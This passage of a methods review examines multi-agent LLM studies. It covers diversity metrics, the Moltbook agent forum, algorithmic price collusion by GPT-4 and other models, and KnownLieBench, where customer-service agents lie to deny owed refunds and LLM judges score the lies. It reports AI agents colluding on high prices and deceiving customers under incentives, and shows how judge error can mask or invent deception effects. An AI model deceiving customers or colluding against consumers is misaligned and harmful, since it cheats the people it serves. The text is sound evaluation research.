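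The paper also concludes that designs that preserve independence, such as blind writing, in which agents write their first thoughts without seeing one another's, yield higher diversity. Blind writing did have the highest diversity at the start of a discussion. In the final proposals, however, blind writing among senior agents had a within-topic Vendi score of 2.67, compared with 3.13 for a discussion in which everyone saw everything, and it scored lower on all 20 topics. Among junior agents, the two designs hardly differed. Mean distance showed the same pattern, so the result depends on whether researchers measure early contributions or finished proposals.

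The claim that mixing language models helps only teams with authority also depends on sample size. Chen and colleagues compared single-model teams, which had 50 sessions on each of 20 topics, with mixed-model teams, which had 25 sessions on each of five topics. Mixing appeared to lower the score of junior teams by 4%. When they ran mixed junior teams for 50 sessions on each of the 20 topics, the score was 23% higher than with one model. The larger experiment is better evidence because it compares equal numbers of texts on the same topics.

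### Changing the embedding model

The choice of embedding model is also part of the choice of metric, and *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing it. Groups of 2 to 16 agents answered questions from seven benchmarks, either by voting or after a debate. Some groups were uniform, while others mixed personas, language models or both. Yang, Qu and colleagues measured the variety of the agents' reasoning with an "effective channel count", which by its formula is the Vendi score with cosine similarity.

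They then recalculated the scores with a smaller embedding model. Within each benchmark and type of group, they ranked the combinations of group size and method by diversity under each embedding model, and the two models' rankings correlated at 0.91 on average. But the correlation between diversity and accuracy fell from 0.40 to 0.23, so diversity accounted for only 5% of the variation in accuracy, down from 16%.

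The two results are compatible because they cover different comparisons. The 0.91 figure covers only groups that differ in size and method but share a type and a benchmark. The Vendi score tends to rise with the number of texts under any embedding model, so some agreement between embedding models is almost guaranteed. The correlation with accuracy also covers differences between benchmarks and between types of group, where the embedding models could disagree much more. A rank correlation across types of group, at a fixed size, would be a harder test of their agreement.

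The association between diversity and accuracy had the same sign after the swap, but not the same strength. The most practical finding does not depend on embeddings. Two agents with different models and personas answered 67.7% of questions correctly by voting, compared with 65.3% for 16 uniform agents.

Despite that finding, a larger increase in the diversity score does not always bring a larger increase in accuracy. On ARC, a set of science questions, giving the voting agents different personas raised the diversity score from 1.20 to 1.35 but accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Giving them different models raised the score less, to 1.25, but accuracy by 2.5 points. Debate produced the same ordering.

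Yang and colleagues argue that the useful kind of diversity is variety among correct answers. Adding this measure to a model based on group size and type explained a further 33% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 15% for overall diversity. But part of that advantage is circular, because more accurate groups have more correct answers and the score rises with the number of answers. If any two correct answers have a similarity of 0.8, a group of 16 with six correct answers scores 2.1, and one with fourteen scores 2.6. Scoring the same number of correct answers from every group would remove the problem.

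### A stable average on Moltbook

Moltbook is a forum where AI agents post, comment and vote in topical communities called submolts, while people can only watch. For *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) collected 290,251 posts that 38,830 agents made between Moltbook's launch in late January 2026 and 8 February. They used five kinds of measure to test whether participating in the forum changed the agents.

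| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic stabilisation | Similarity between the average posts of different days, and between individual posts | Averages nearly identical after the first days; individual posts remained dissimilar |
| Lexical turnover | Share of phrases that appear for the first time each day, and share that disappear | Both settled above zero |
| Individual inertia | Change in an agent's posts over time, after upvotes and after commenting on another post | Modest change over time, with no sign of a response to upvotes or interaction |
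| Influence persistence | Agents with the highest PageRank (a measure of network importance) each day | Different agents on different days |
| Collective consensus | Answers to 45 posts asking for influential users or notable posts | 15 posts received comments; one received valid references |

Li and colleagues conclude that the society stabilised as a whole while its members stayed different. Both can be true because the daily average of posts, like average opinion, does not measure spread. If half the posts each day are about philosophy and half about software, the average stays the same although the posts have little in common. It also stays the same if every agent switches topic, provided equal numbers switch each way.

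But the early rise in stability may reflect only the growing number of posts. Suppose any two posts have an average similarity of s, whether they come from the same day or from different days. The similarity between the averages of two days with N posts each is then roughly

s / (s + (1 − s)/N).

If posts have an average cosine similarity of 0.1 to one another, the averages of two days' posts have a similarity of about 0.53 with 10 posts a day, 0.92 with 100 and 0.999 with 10,000. Chance differences between posts cancel out in a large average, so days look more alike as the number of posts grows, even if the content has not changed. Moltbook grew from 19 interacting agents on 28 January to 3,254 two days later. Drawing the same number of posts from each day would show whether its content really settled.

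The same problem affects the finding that active agents changed less. Li and colleagues compared the average of each agent's earlier posts with the average of its later ones, and averages of more posts vary less. They acknowledge that small samples may explain the greater variation among less active agents.

The similarity between individual posts does not rise with the number of posts in this way. That similarity stayed low, while the similarity of posts to their ten nearest neighbours rose for the first three days and then held steady. These measures are better evidence that the posts did not become more uniform during those days. Lexical turnover adds little evidence, because rare phrases appear and disappear in any large collection of text, and a phrase counts as gone even if it was used again after the data ended.

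Li and colleagues also tested whether agents respond to upvotes. They measured whether an agent's next posts moved towards its most popular recent posts and away from its least popular ones, then repeated the calculation with the votes reassigned at random. The distributions for real and shuffled votes were almost the same. This rules out a large response by most agents, but not a small one, because two distributions can overlap heavily and still have slightly different averages. The difference in averages, with its uncertainty, would be more informative.

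### A study with the opposite conclusion

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,335 agents until the end of February and concluded that the agents respond strongly to upvotes and converge on community norms. It used the same embedding model as Li and colleagues, so the embedding does not explain the disagreement between the two studies.

To look for norms, they grouped the posts in each of 189 submolts into clusters of similar texts. A language model then read the ten posts nearest the centre of each cluster and judged whether they followed a clear shared pattern. It found at least one cluster with such a pattern in 130 submolts. But posts near the centre of a cluster are alike because of how the clusters are made, and the test does not compare earlier posts with later ones, so it shows that many submolts have recurring kinds of post but not that agents converged on them.

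For upvotes, Feng and colleagues calculated the share of an agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one. This was about 60% for the most popular agents and about 35% for less popular ones, which they attribute to popular agents responding more strongly to rewards. But if the most upvoted of n posts is equally likely to be any of them, the expected share is (n − 1)/(2n), which is 33% for three posts and 49% for 50, so agents that post rarely would have a low expected share even if votes had no effect. This leaves only the popular agents' excess over one half unexplained, and that could have arisen because early posts had less competition for votes.

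They also found that the average similarity between an agent's posts and its self-description fell from 0.345 to 0.256 after its most upvoted post. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result, since an agent's posts can become less like its self-description without becoming more like the content that earned it votes. The drop is only weak evidence that votes caused it, because similarity to the self-description declined over agents' first week anyway. Comparison with the shuffled baseline is the better test of whether votes influence content, and it showed no sign that they do.

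The choice of posts and dates matters even more. In Feng and colleagues' data, 57.2% of all posts were messages in a standard format for trading a token on the site. On 9 February, the day after Li and colleagues' data end, such messages made up 96% of posts. Two posts picked at random from that day had about a 92% chance of both being token messages, so average similarity would have been very high. Li and colleagues also removed any post repeated more than 1,000 times without variation. This is reasonable for studying conversation, but it excludes the most uniform behaviour when the aim is to measure similarity.

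Feng and colleagues' figures also weaken the test of collective consensus. Of Li and colleagues' 45 questions, 30 (67%) received no comments, but neither did 65.6% of all posts over the full month. The questions may therefore have gone unanswered because agents seldom commented on any post, although most posts in the earlier data did receive comments.

It is also uncertain how much of this behaviour came from the agents. Feng and colleagues cite Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which used the timing of activity to separate human-influenced from autonomous behaviour and traced many of the site's viral phenomena to people. If thousands of owners told their agents to trade the same token, their uniformity would not show that agents influenced one another. Human direction could also explain a lack of change, since an agent following its owner's standing instructions is unlikely to adapt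 to its neighbours. Recalculating both studies' measures without accounts that appear human-directed would show how much each conclusion depends on them.

### Which differences count

Whether two texts differ in a way that matters depends on what they are for. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes eight kinds of task and defines meaningful variety separately for each. Answers to a mathematics problem should agree on the solution but may use different methods. Stories should differ in plot or setting. For a question with one right answer, a population loses nothing by giving the same answer every time.

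The researchers tested this idea on 105 pairs of responses from seven of the eight kinds of task. Volunteers marked each pair as "same" or "different", and the researchers correlated the majority verdict with several metrics. Vocabulary diversity correlated at 0.63 and embedding distance at 0.78. LLM judges given the definition for the relevant task reached 0.90 to 0.94.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to embeddings. The judges and the volunteers both gave yes-or-no verdicts, which can correlate perfectly. Embedding distance is continuous, so its rank correlation with a two-valued verdict cannot exceed about 0.87, even if every "different" pair is farther apart than every "same" pair. The limit is lower when one verdict is rare. For questions with one right answer, embedding distance correlated at 0.43, which is the maximum possible if the volunteers marked only one of the 15 pairs as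 different. A fairer test would choose a cut-off for embedding distance using some pairs and count its errors on others.

The argument for defining diversity by task does not depend on this result. Chen and colleagues measured whole proposals, so two proposals that test the same hypothesis with different methods count as partly different. A funder looking for new hypotheses might consider them duplicates, but a funder worried that a single method will fail might not.

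A pooled diversity score also doesn't distinguish variety within groups from variety between them. Suppose ten teams each write ten proposals. In one design, each team repeats a single idea that no other team has. In another, every team produces the same ten ideas. Both designs yield ten ideas, each proposed ten times, so the pooled Vendi score is 10 in both. Within a team, the score is 1 in the first design and 10 in the second. The second design is far more useful to someone who consults only one team, but consulting more teams brings new ideas only in the first.

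The two studies' results suggest that posts on Moltbook could follow a common pattern within each submolt while varying widely across the site. In Chen and colleagues' sessions, ideas within a discussion became more varied from round to round, so their "collapse" refers to similarity between the proposals of separate sessions, not to agents in one conversation becoming more alike.

The same issue arises with language models. Jain and colleagues study how much one model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly, and distinguish this from similarity between models. When asked for a metaphor about time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all tended to compare it to a river. Jain and colleagues suggest that making each model's answers more varied may also make the models less alike. This would not necessarily happen, because all three models could learn to offer the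 same ten metaphors.

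## Collusion among pricing agents

Sellers also become alike when they settle on the same high price. They may do so because each would punish the other for undercutting, or because both misjudge the market in the same way. Customers pay the same either way, but economists usually call only the first case collusion. Many reports of colluding AI agents rely on prices or profits alone, which cannot distinguish the two cases.

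### The pricing game

Most of these studies use a market from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* studied Q-learning, an algorithm that learns by trial and error how much each action is worth. In each period, two firms set prices at the same time, and customers then buy one of the two products or nothing. Because the products differ slightly, a firm loses customers gradually as it raises its price. The firms see both prices before the next period.

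In the standard version, each unit costs 1 to make. At the competitive price of 1.47, neither firm could earn more that period by changing only its own price (a Nash equilibrium). The monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would choose, is 1.92. With 100 potential customers, each firm earns 22.3 per period at the competitive price and 33.7 at the monopoly price.

High prices are hard to sustain in this game. If both firms charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to 1.66, it earns about 41 that period, a gain of 7. But if the cut leads to even one period of competitive pricing, the firm loses about 11, more than it gained. A cartel therefore needs strategies that punish undercutting, and a record of high prices does not show whether the firms have them. Calvano and colleagues found that their algorithms punished undercutting for a limited time, then gradually returned to cooperation.

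### Two indices

Researchers usually report where an outcome lies between the two benchmarks. If p and π are the average price and profit, N marks the competitive benchmark and M the monopoly one, then

price index = (p − p_N) / (p_M − p_N)

profit index = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N).

Both are 0 at competition and 1 at monopoly, but they can differ everywhere else. Suppose two firms sell identical goods that cost 20 to make, and customers buy 100 − p units at price p. All customers buy from the cheaper firm, so competition pushes the price down to 20.

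| Price | Units sold | Total profit | Price index | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 60 | 1,200 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 1 | 1 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,200 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A price halfway between cost and the monopoly price has a price index of 0.50 but a profit index of 0.75, because profit flattens near its peak. In this market, a price index of x gives a profit index of 1 − (1 − x)². The profit index falls when the price rises above the monopoly level, so a profit index of 0.75 could mean a price of 40 or 80.

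### GPT-4 as a pricing agent

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the Q-learners with GPT-4. In December 2023 and January 2024, they ran 42 games of 300 periods each. The agents saw up to 100 past periods and their own notes, but not the demand function, and they could not communicate. Every prompt told the agent to maximise long-run profit, and none mentioned collusion. In half of the games, the prompt also warned against actions that undermine profitability (the "profit prompt"). In the other half, it also said that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales (the "undercutting prompt").

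Prices and profits in the last 50 periods were above the competitive level under both prompts. The profit prompt led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits close to the monopoly level. Under the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69 (a price index of 0.48) and the average profit was 28.6 (a profit index of 0.55).

The finding that GPT-4 agents charge prices above the competitive level therefore holds on both indices, as does the direction of the prompt effect. The difference between prompts was much clearer in prices (p < 0.00001) than in profits (p < 0.05). This is expected near the monopoly price, where raising prices further adds little profit or reduces it.

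Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt condition with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. They describe both the average price (1.79) and the average profit (27.2) as about halfway between the benchmarks, but the price index is 0.70 and the profit index is 0.43. If both firms had charged 1.79 in every period of every run, the profit index would have been 0.89. Prices must have varied widely between runs, firms or periods, so the average price does not describe a typical market.

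The prompt effect also appeared in another model, though prices above the competitive level were less widespread. Garra (2026) used the same design with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. The profit prompt again produced significantly higher prices and profits than the undercutting prompt. But the average price under the undercutting prompt was below the competitive level, and only 29% of runs exceeded that level.

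### Evidence on the agents' reasons

Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as learning algorithms producing prices above the competitive level without human design. The price and profit results are enough to show collusion under that definition. The researchers also looked for signs of punishment in three ways.

First, they searched the agents' written plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt.

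To test whether such plans affect prices, the researchers reset games to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its notes on what it had learned. Prices rose by 0.039, or about 0.09 on the price index. When the new sentence was about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. The notes were erased in both cases, so the erasure may have affected prices but can't explain the whole result. This is good evidence that an agent's written plan influences its price. It doesn't show that a rival would retaliate, and as with other self-reports, agents may write about price wars without ever starting one.

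Finally, Fish and colleagues tested whether agents respond to each other's prices. When a rival's price had been 10 cents lower in the previous period, agents with the profit prompt charged about 1 cent less (a coefficient of 0.103), and agents with the undercutting prompt charged about 0.2 cents less (0.022). They interpret this as consistent with reward and punishment. But a firm that only wants to maximise its current profit also lowers its price when its rival does, because it would otherwise lose customers.

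### Forcing an agent to undercut

To test for punishment directly, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied running markets and forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single period. They compared its rival's next price with the rival's price in the original market. Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and one cuts its price to 1.63. A rival that ignores the cut stays at 1.81, which is a response of 0. A rival that matches it charges 1.63, which is a response of 1. A firm that maximises only its current profit would charge about 1.74, a response of roughly 0.4. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment if it is stronger than this and the cut is unprofitable for the firm that made it.

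They tested Q-learners, GPT-5.2 and small language models they had trained with reinforcement learning. Each row of the table describes a market in which both firms use the same agent.

| Agent | Price index | Profit index | Rival's response | Does undercutting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.73 | 0.86 | 1.30 | no |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against copies of itself | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 | no clear effect |
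| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copies its last price | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.00 | yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that often undercuts | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1.00 | no |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.23 | 0.27 | 1.01 | no clear effect |

The third and fourth rows have almost identical prices and profits but opposite strategies. An agent trained against a rival that copied every price cut learned to keep its price high, but never learned to respond to cuts. When two copies of this agent play each other, either firm could therefore gain by undercutting the other by 10%. An agent trained against a rival that often undercut it learned to match cuts, so undercutting a copy of this agent by 10% loses money. No price or profit index could distinguish these two markets, and neither could a regression like the one Fish and colleagues used, because prices in both markets almost never change.

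The punishment in the fourth row is weak. Only four of nine training runs produced it, and price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. The test could also miss agents that punish only repeated undercutting. The result is better evidence that different strategies can produce equal outcomes than it is for any general claim about what agents learn in training.

For GPT-5.2, the conclusion depends on the measure. The average price was above the monopoly level, but the average profit was not significantly above the competitive level, and the agents matched price cuts in full. Only two of the eight games looked like a cartel. In another, both firms settled far above the monopoly price and earned 39% less than they would have under competition. The agents could therefore punish price cuts, but they seldom used this ability to sustain a profitable price. Tran and Yu's games lasted 100 periods,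 and prices in two of them were still falling at the end, which may explain why the price index was higher than the 0.70 in Fish and colleagues' longer games.

Tran and Yu also found that the regression can mislead. They told gpt-oss-20b, an open model, to care only about the current period, which removes any reason to punish. Its coefficient on the rival's previous price was 0.21, twice that of GPT-4.

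Changing the currency unit is another useful check. Multiplying every price and cost by ten doesn't change the price index of a competitive or collusive equilibrium. But the index for Qwen3-32B, an untrained model, fell from 0.96, almost the monopoly level, to 0.25. Its near-monopoly price at the original scale therefore came at least partly from how it handles particular numbers.

### Markets with different agents

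Real sellers are unlikely to all use the same agent, and several studies have tested whether differences between agents weaken collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1 and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level. Two agents prompted to value future profit set prices 22% above that level. The increase fell to 10% when one agent valued only current profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's past prices.

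This claim is based on prices. The benchmarks are the same in all three cases, so the price index falls in the same proportion and the conclusion holds. Keppo and colleagues attribute the fall to a loss of credible punishment, which prices alone cannot confirm. A forced price cut would test that explanation.

Their results for larger markets need more care, because adding sellers changes the benchmarks. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two patient agents and 36% above it with three. With the demand parameters that Calvano and colleagues used, a monopolist would charge 31% more than competitors in a market with two products and 46% more in one with three. The price index would then be 0.72 with two agents and 0.78 with three, so most of the apparent increase in collusion would disappear. Prices were 11% above the competitive level with four agents and 3% above it with five,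 which would be a decline on either measure.

Mixing models from different companies has less consistent effects. Lee (2026) reports in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that in *Institutional AI* (2026), where firms choose quantities instead of prices, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. In September 2026, Lee then ran a pricing game with four sellers, using the cheapest current models from four companies with little or no reasoning. Each combination of models played 20 games of 200 periods.

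The table includes consumer surplus, which is the value customers get from their purchases beyond what they pay. The last column shows how much of it they lost, from 0 at competition to 1 at monopoly. (Lee's own index runs in the opposite direction.)

| Sellers | Price index | Profit index | Consumers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.19 |
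| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | 1.78 | −0.15 | 1.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 1.03 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The all-GPT market has the highest price and the lowest profit. In most of its games, prices rose so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped buying. Someone who saw only the profit index might think these sellers had competed fiercely. Lee recognises this problem and reports price and profit together.

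A market with one seller of each kind is less collusive than the average same-model market by all three measures. The profit index falls from 0.40 to 0.02, the price index from 1.04 to 0.11, and consumers' loss from 0.83 to 0.06.

Lee's claim that adding Gemini makes a market more collusive depends on the profit index. The Gemini–DeepSeek market has a profit index of 0.73, against an average of 0.48 for the two same-model markets, but its price index is 0.68, below their average of 0.79. The Gemini–Claude market also has a higher profit index and a slightly lower price index than its two same-model markets. The likely reason is that four of the 20 all-Gemini games settled well above the monopoly price, which raised the average price and reduced the average profit. Such games were mostly absent when Gemini was mixed with another model, so sellers gained without customers losing more. The seven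 profit effects are also uncertain, since none stayed significant in Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Who raises prices and who gains

Market-wide averages also don't show how sellers split the gains. In the Gemini–DeepSeek market, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and had a profit index of 0.59, while DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and had an index of 0.87. Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price of any model, and prices in its markets tended to settle high. Its competitors then charged slightly less and sold more. Fish and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with GPT-4. When an agent with the undercutting prompt competed with one that had the profit prompt, the undercutting agent charged less and earned more.

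Across Lee's two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee writes that the same order appeared in the market with one seller of each kind, but there Claude (0.16) earned slightly more than DeepSeek (0.12). Only profit can support a claim about which model gains. Ranking by price would put Gemini ahead of Claude and DeepSeek in the two-model markets where it faced each of them, even though it earned less than either.

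Lee's data also raise doubts about whether sellers enforced the high prices. Gemini and Claude had the most profitable same-model markets, but after period 30, Gemini sellers cut their price only 22% of the time after a rival newly undercut them, and Claude sellers only 18%. Many of those undercuts may have been too small to deserve a response, but a test that forced a seller to cut its price might show that these markets were not collusive in the strict sense.

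### Genuine or spurious collusion

Economists were debating whether algorithms really collude before they tested language models. In Tran and Yu's simulated asset market, for example, Q-learning traders held back their orders and all gained from it, as members of a cartel would. But a trader that placed larger orders increased its own profit, and the others did not respond. The traders had held back because large orders had, by chance, performed badly during learning. Critics call this outcome spurious collusion.

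Keppo and colleagues argue that the distinction matters little for consumers, because high prices harm them whatever the cause. They add that nobody can verify how human executives reason either, and that enforcement targets their conduct. This is a good argument against requiring proof of what an agent "intended", but a weaker one against testing how an agent responds to undercutting, because that response is conduct.

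Tran and Yu argue that the remedy depends on the strategy. Hiding rivals' prices from an agent could stop it from matching their cuts, but would not affect an agent that always charges twice its cost. The strategy also helps predict whether high prices will last. A newcomer that undercuts the other sellers by 10% would profit in a market where nobody responds, and others might follow. If the established sellers match the cut, the newcomer has less reason to undercut them.

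Some remedies work without this information. Garra subtracted expected damages for overcharging from agents' payoffs, and prices under the profit prompt fell close to the competitive level. Tran and Yu concede that the distinction is less sharp for language models than for human cartels. When they told GPT-5.2 that only current profit counted, it followed price cuts by 0.40 instead of matching them in full, although its notes still contained the rule to match. Changing a prompt can therefore remove real punishment as well as a mistaken pricing rule.

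The legal argument for testing strategies is weaker than the practical one, because competition law generally targets agreements, and sellers that learn to punish each other without communicating may not break it. Forcing one seller to cut its price can show that punishment sustains a high price, but not that the high price is illegal.

Both sides are right about different questions, and each question needs its own measure.

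| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Do customers pay more than under competition? | Price index |
| How much worse off are they? | Consumer surplus, especially if prices pass the monopoly level |
| Do sellers gain, and which ones? | Profit index, for the market and for each seller |
| Does the threat of punishment keep prices high? | Rival's response to a forced cut, and whether the cut pays |
| Did sellers break the law? | Usually evidence of an agreement, which none of these measures provides |

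In a simulation, Tran and Yu's test takes about as many resources as the original run, so researchers who claim that agents enforce high prices have little reason to omit it. Regulators cannot copy a real market, so they would have to test a seller's agent in a replica, or compare similar markets after a price cut and accept a less certain answer.

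## Deception scored by language-model judges

Logs record price cuts as numbers, but to find out whether an agent lied, someone has to read the conversation. In large studies, the reader is usually another language model, called an LLM judge. Judges make mistakes, and if a judge makes more of them in one condition than in another, the difference can create a false effect or hide a real one.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) presents KnownLieBench, a test of whether customer-service agents lie when their company would profit from the lie. The researchers tested 18 models with GPT-5.1 as the judge, then had four other judges grade some of the same conversations.

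### Checking that the agent knew

Each of the benchmark's 112 cases combines a written rule, a customer record and a request, in one of eight domains such as refunds, security deposits and debt collection. The company owes the customer the requested remedy in 64 cases, and a refusal is correct in the other 48. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false, so before each conversation the model answers a neutral question about what the policy entitles the customer to. The main deception scores cover only cases where the remedy is owed and the model answered this question correctly. Depending on the model, these were 89% to 100% of the cases where the remedy is owed.

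Each case then runs under three conditions. In the control, the agent's instructions are to follow the policy. In the incentive condition, a private note gives the agent a business goal, such as avoiding cash refunds, without mentioning lying. The researchers call lies in this condition emergent. The note for refunds says to avoid them "by any means available to you", which puts more pressure on the agent than a conflict of interest alone would. In the instructed condition, the prompt tells the agent to deny the remedy and make up a reason, with examples.

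The knowledge check covers only the entitlement. The judge also counts invented fees and deadlines as lies, though an agent might believe them. Such mistakes seem to be rare without an incentive, since no model's lie rate in the control exceeded 2.1%. The researchers also tried a narrower count, limited to conversations in which the agent never disclosed the owed remedy. This lowered the lie rate from 21.9% to 14.7% in the incentive condition and from 63.3% to 52.1% in the instructed one. Instruction increased lying on both counts, but with the narrower count the difference between conditions fell from 41 to 37 percentage points, while the ratio rose from 2.9 to 3.5.

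### Lying, succeeding and getting caught

The customer is also a language model. Its trust level starts at 0.85, 0.50 or 0.20 and changes after each conversation. At high trust, it is prompted to give the agent the benefit of the doubt, and at low trust, to check the agent's claims.

The lie rate is the share of scored conversations that contain a lie, averaged over the eight domains. The detection rate is the share of lies that the customer catches. The success rate is the share of lies where the customer misses the lie and the company withholds the remedy. In debt collection, a lie succeeds if the customer misses it. The detection and success rates can add up to less than 100%, because an agent can tell an undetected lie and still grant the refund.

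The table covers the 11 models that lied in at least 20% of low-trust conversations in the incentive condition. The last row shows the average of each model's lie rate multiplied by its success rate.

| | Incentive, low trust | Incentive, high trust | Instructed, low trust | Instructed, high trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie rate | about 38% | about 38% | about 91% | about 91% |
| Detection rate | 72% | 32% | 95% | 57% |
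| Success rate | 18% | 58% | 5% | 43% |
| Conversations with a successful lie | 7% | 21% | 5% | 39% |

Instruction more than doubles the lie rate, but each instructed lie is less likely to succeed. When customers' trust is high, instruction nearly doubles the share of conversations with a successful lie. The share falls slightly when trust is low, though this could be chance. Part of trust's effect on detection comes from the prompts, which tell suspicious customers to check.

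### Changing the judge

Two people labelled 60 conversations and settled their disagreements. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with these labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5.1 scored 0.815. The four alternative judges then re-graded conversations by three open-weight models in all eight domains, under both deception conditions and at all three trust levels. The last four columns show how far their results were from GPT-5.1's, in percentage points.

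| Judge | Kappa with people | Lie rate, average | Lie rate, largest | Success rate, average | Detection rate, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.883 | 6.84 | 16.15 | 4.98 | 7.58 |
| The same, readable verdicts only | – | 5.40 | 16.15 | 4.98 | 7.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.811 | 3.44 | 10.42 | 6.33 | 7.90 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.772 | 6.37 | 20.31 | 4.84 | 7.54 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.720 | 4.63 | 14.58 | 18.83 | 27.06 |

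Instructed agents lied more than agents with only an incentive in all nine combinations of model and trust level. As trust increased, success rose and detection fell in all six combinations of model and condition. Both results held under every judge, but the effects are large. Among the 11 models above, instruction raised the lie rate by about 53 points, far more than any judge shifted it.

Rankings of models are less secure. Five models had lie rates between 31.8% and 35.9% in the incentive condition at low trust, so a shift of 3 to 7 points could reorder them unless it affected all five equally.

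GPT-5.4-mini agreed least with people and gave the success and detection rates furthest from GPT-5.1's. Claude Haiku agreed best with people but gave the average lie rate furthest from GPT-5.1's. A difference from GPT-5.1 is not necessarily an error, so Claude Haiku may be right where it disagrees with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4-mini was close to GPT-5.1 on lies but far from it on detection, so each measure needs its own check against human labels.

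A judge qualified if its kappa was at least 0.70 on each of two sets of 30 conversations and people rejected no more than 15% of its lie labels. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku qualified. Gemini scored 1.000 on one set and 0.638 on the other. If half the conversations in a set contain lies, each extra disagreement lowers kappa by about 0.07, so Gemini missed the kappa threshold by roughly one conversation.

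### Unreadable verdicts

A judge in KnownLieBench must return its verdict as JSON, a structured data format. If the software cannot read the output, it records "no lie". This is a measurement choice, like counting an unclear reply in the Prisoner's Dilemma as a defection, and it can only lower the measured lie rate. If 5% of verdicts are unreadable at random, true rates of 90% and 40% become 85.5% and 38%, and the gap shrinks from 50 points to 47.5. The distortion could be worse if verdicts that report a lie, which must include a quotation, are unreadable more often than others. Leaving out unreadable verdicts removed about a fifth of the average difference in lie rate between Claude Haiku and GPT-5.1.

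Other researchers handle the same event differently. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, asks the judge once more before recording a failure, then repeats the analysis without those cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, assigns a random label. Bousetouane (2026), in *Human-on-the-Bridge*, retries or switches to another model and logs the problem separately.

### How judge error changes an effect

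Sensitivity is the share of real lies that a judge labels as lies, and specificity is the share of honest conversations that it labels as honest. If the true lie rate is θ, then, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the judge reports

sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Suppose the true lie rates in two conditions are 10% and 20%.

| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
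|---|---|---|
| True lie rate | 10% | 20% |
| Reported with sensitivity 0.8 and specificity 0.9 in both | 17% | 24% |
| Reported if specificity is 0.8 in condition 1 only | 26% | 24% |

When the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions, the gap is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.7, but the order stays the same. With more false alarms in condition 1, the order reverses, even though the judge is still right about 80% of the conversations there.

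Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a case where this may have happened. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, then received follow-up prompts that either neutrally asked them to reconsider or pressured them. The automatic scorer had an F1 score of 0.916 (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases flagged), but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompts, in small samples. According to the scorer, a prompt that expressed certainty in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points. Two other raters put the increase at 2.3 points, and the main rater's confidence interval included zero. Both raters were also language models, so this shows that the effect depends on the rater but not which rater is right.

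Li compared judges with recorded outcomes. In one test, two customer-service agents differed by nine points in how often they left a company's database in the correct state. One of four judges ranked them in the opposite order because it penalised a procedural habit that the database check did not measure. If the company's rules forbid that habit, the judge was measuring something different and was not necessarily mistaken.

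A false reversal of this kind is unlikely to explain KnownLieBench's main result. People rejected 9.3% of GPT-5.1's lie labels, far too few to close the gap between an average lie rate of about 25% under the incentive and 69% under instruction. Judge errors could more easily reverse smaller differences. The low lie rates in the control show that GPT-5.1 rarely mislabels statements as lies when agents have no reason to mislead. But an agent with an incentive can steer customers and leave things out without lying, and a judge could more easily mistake that for a lie.

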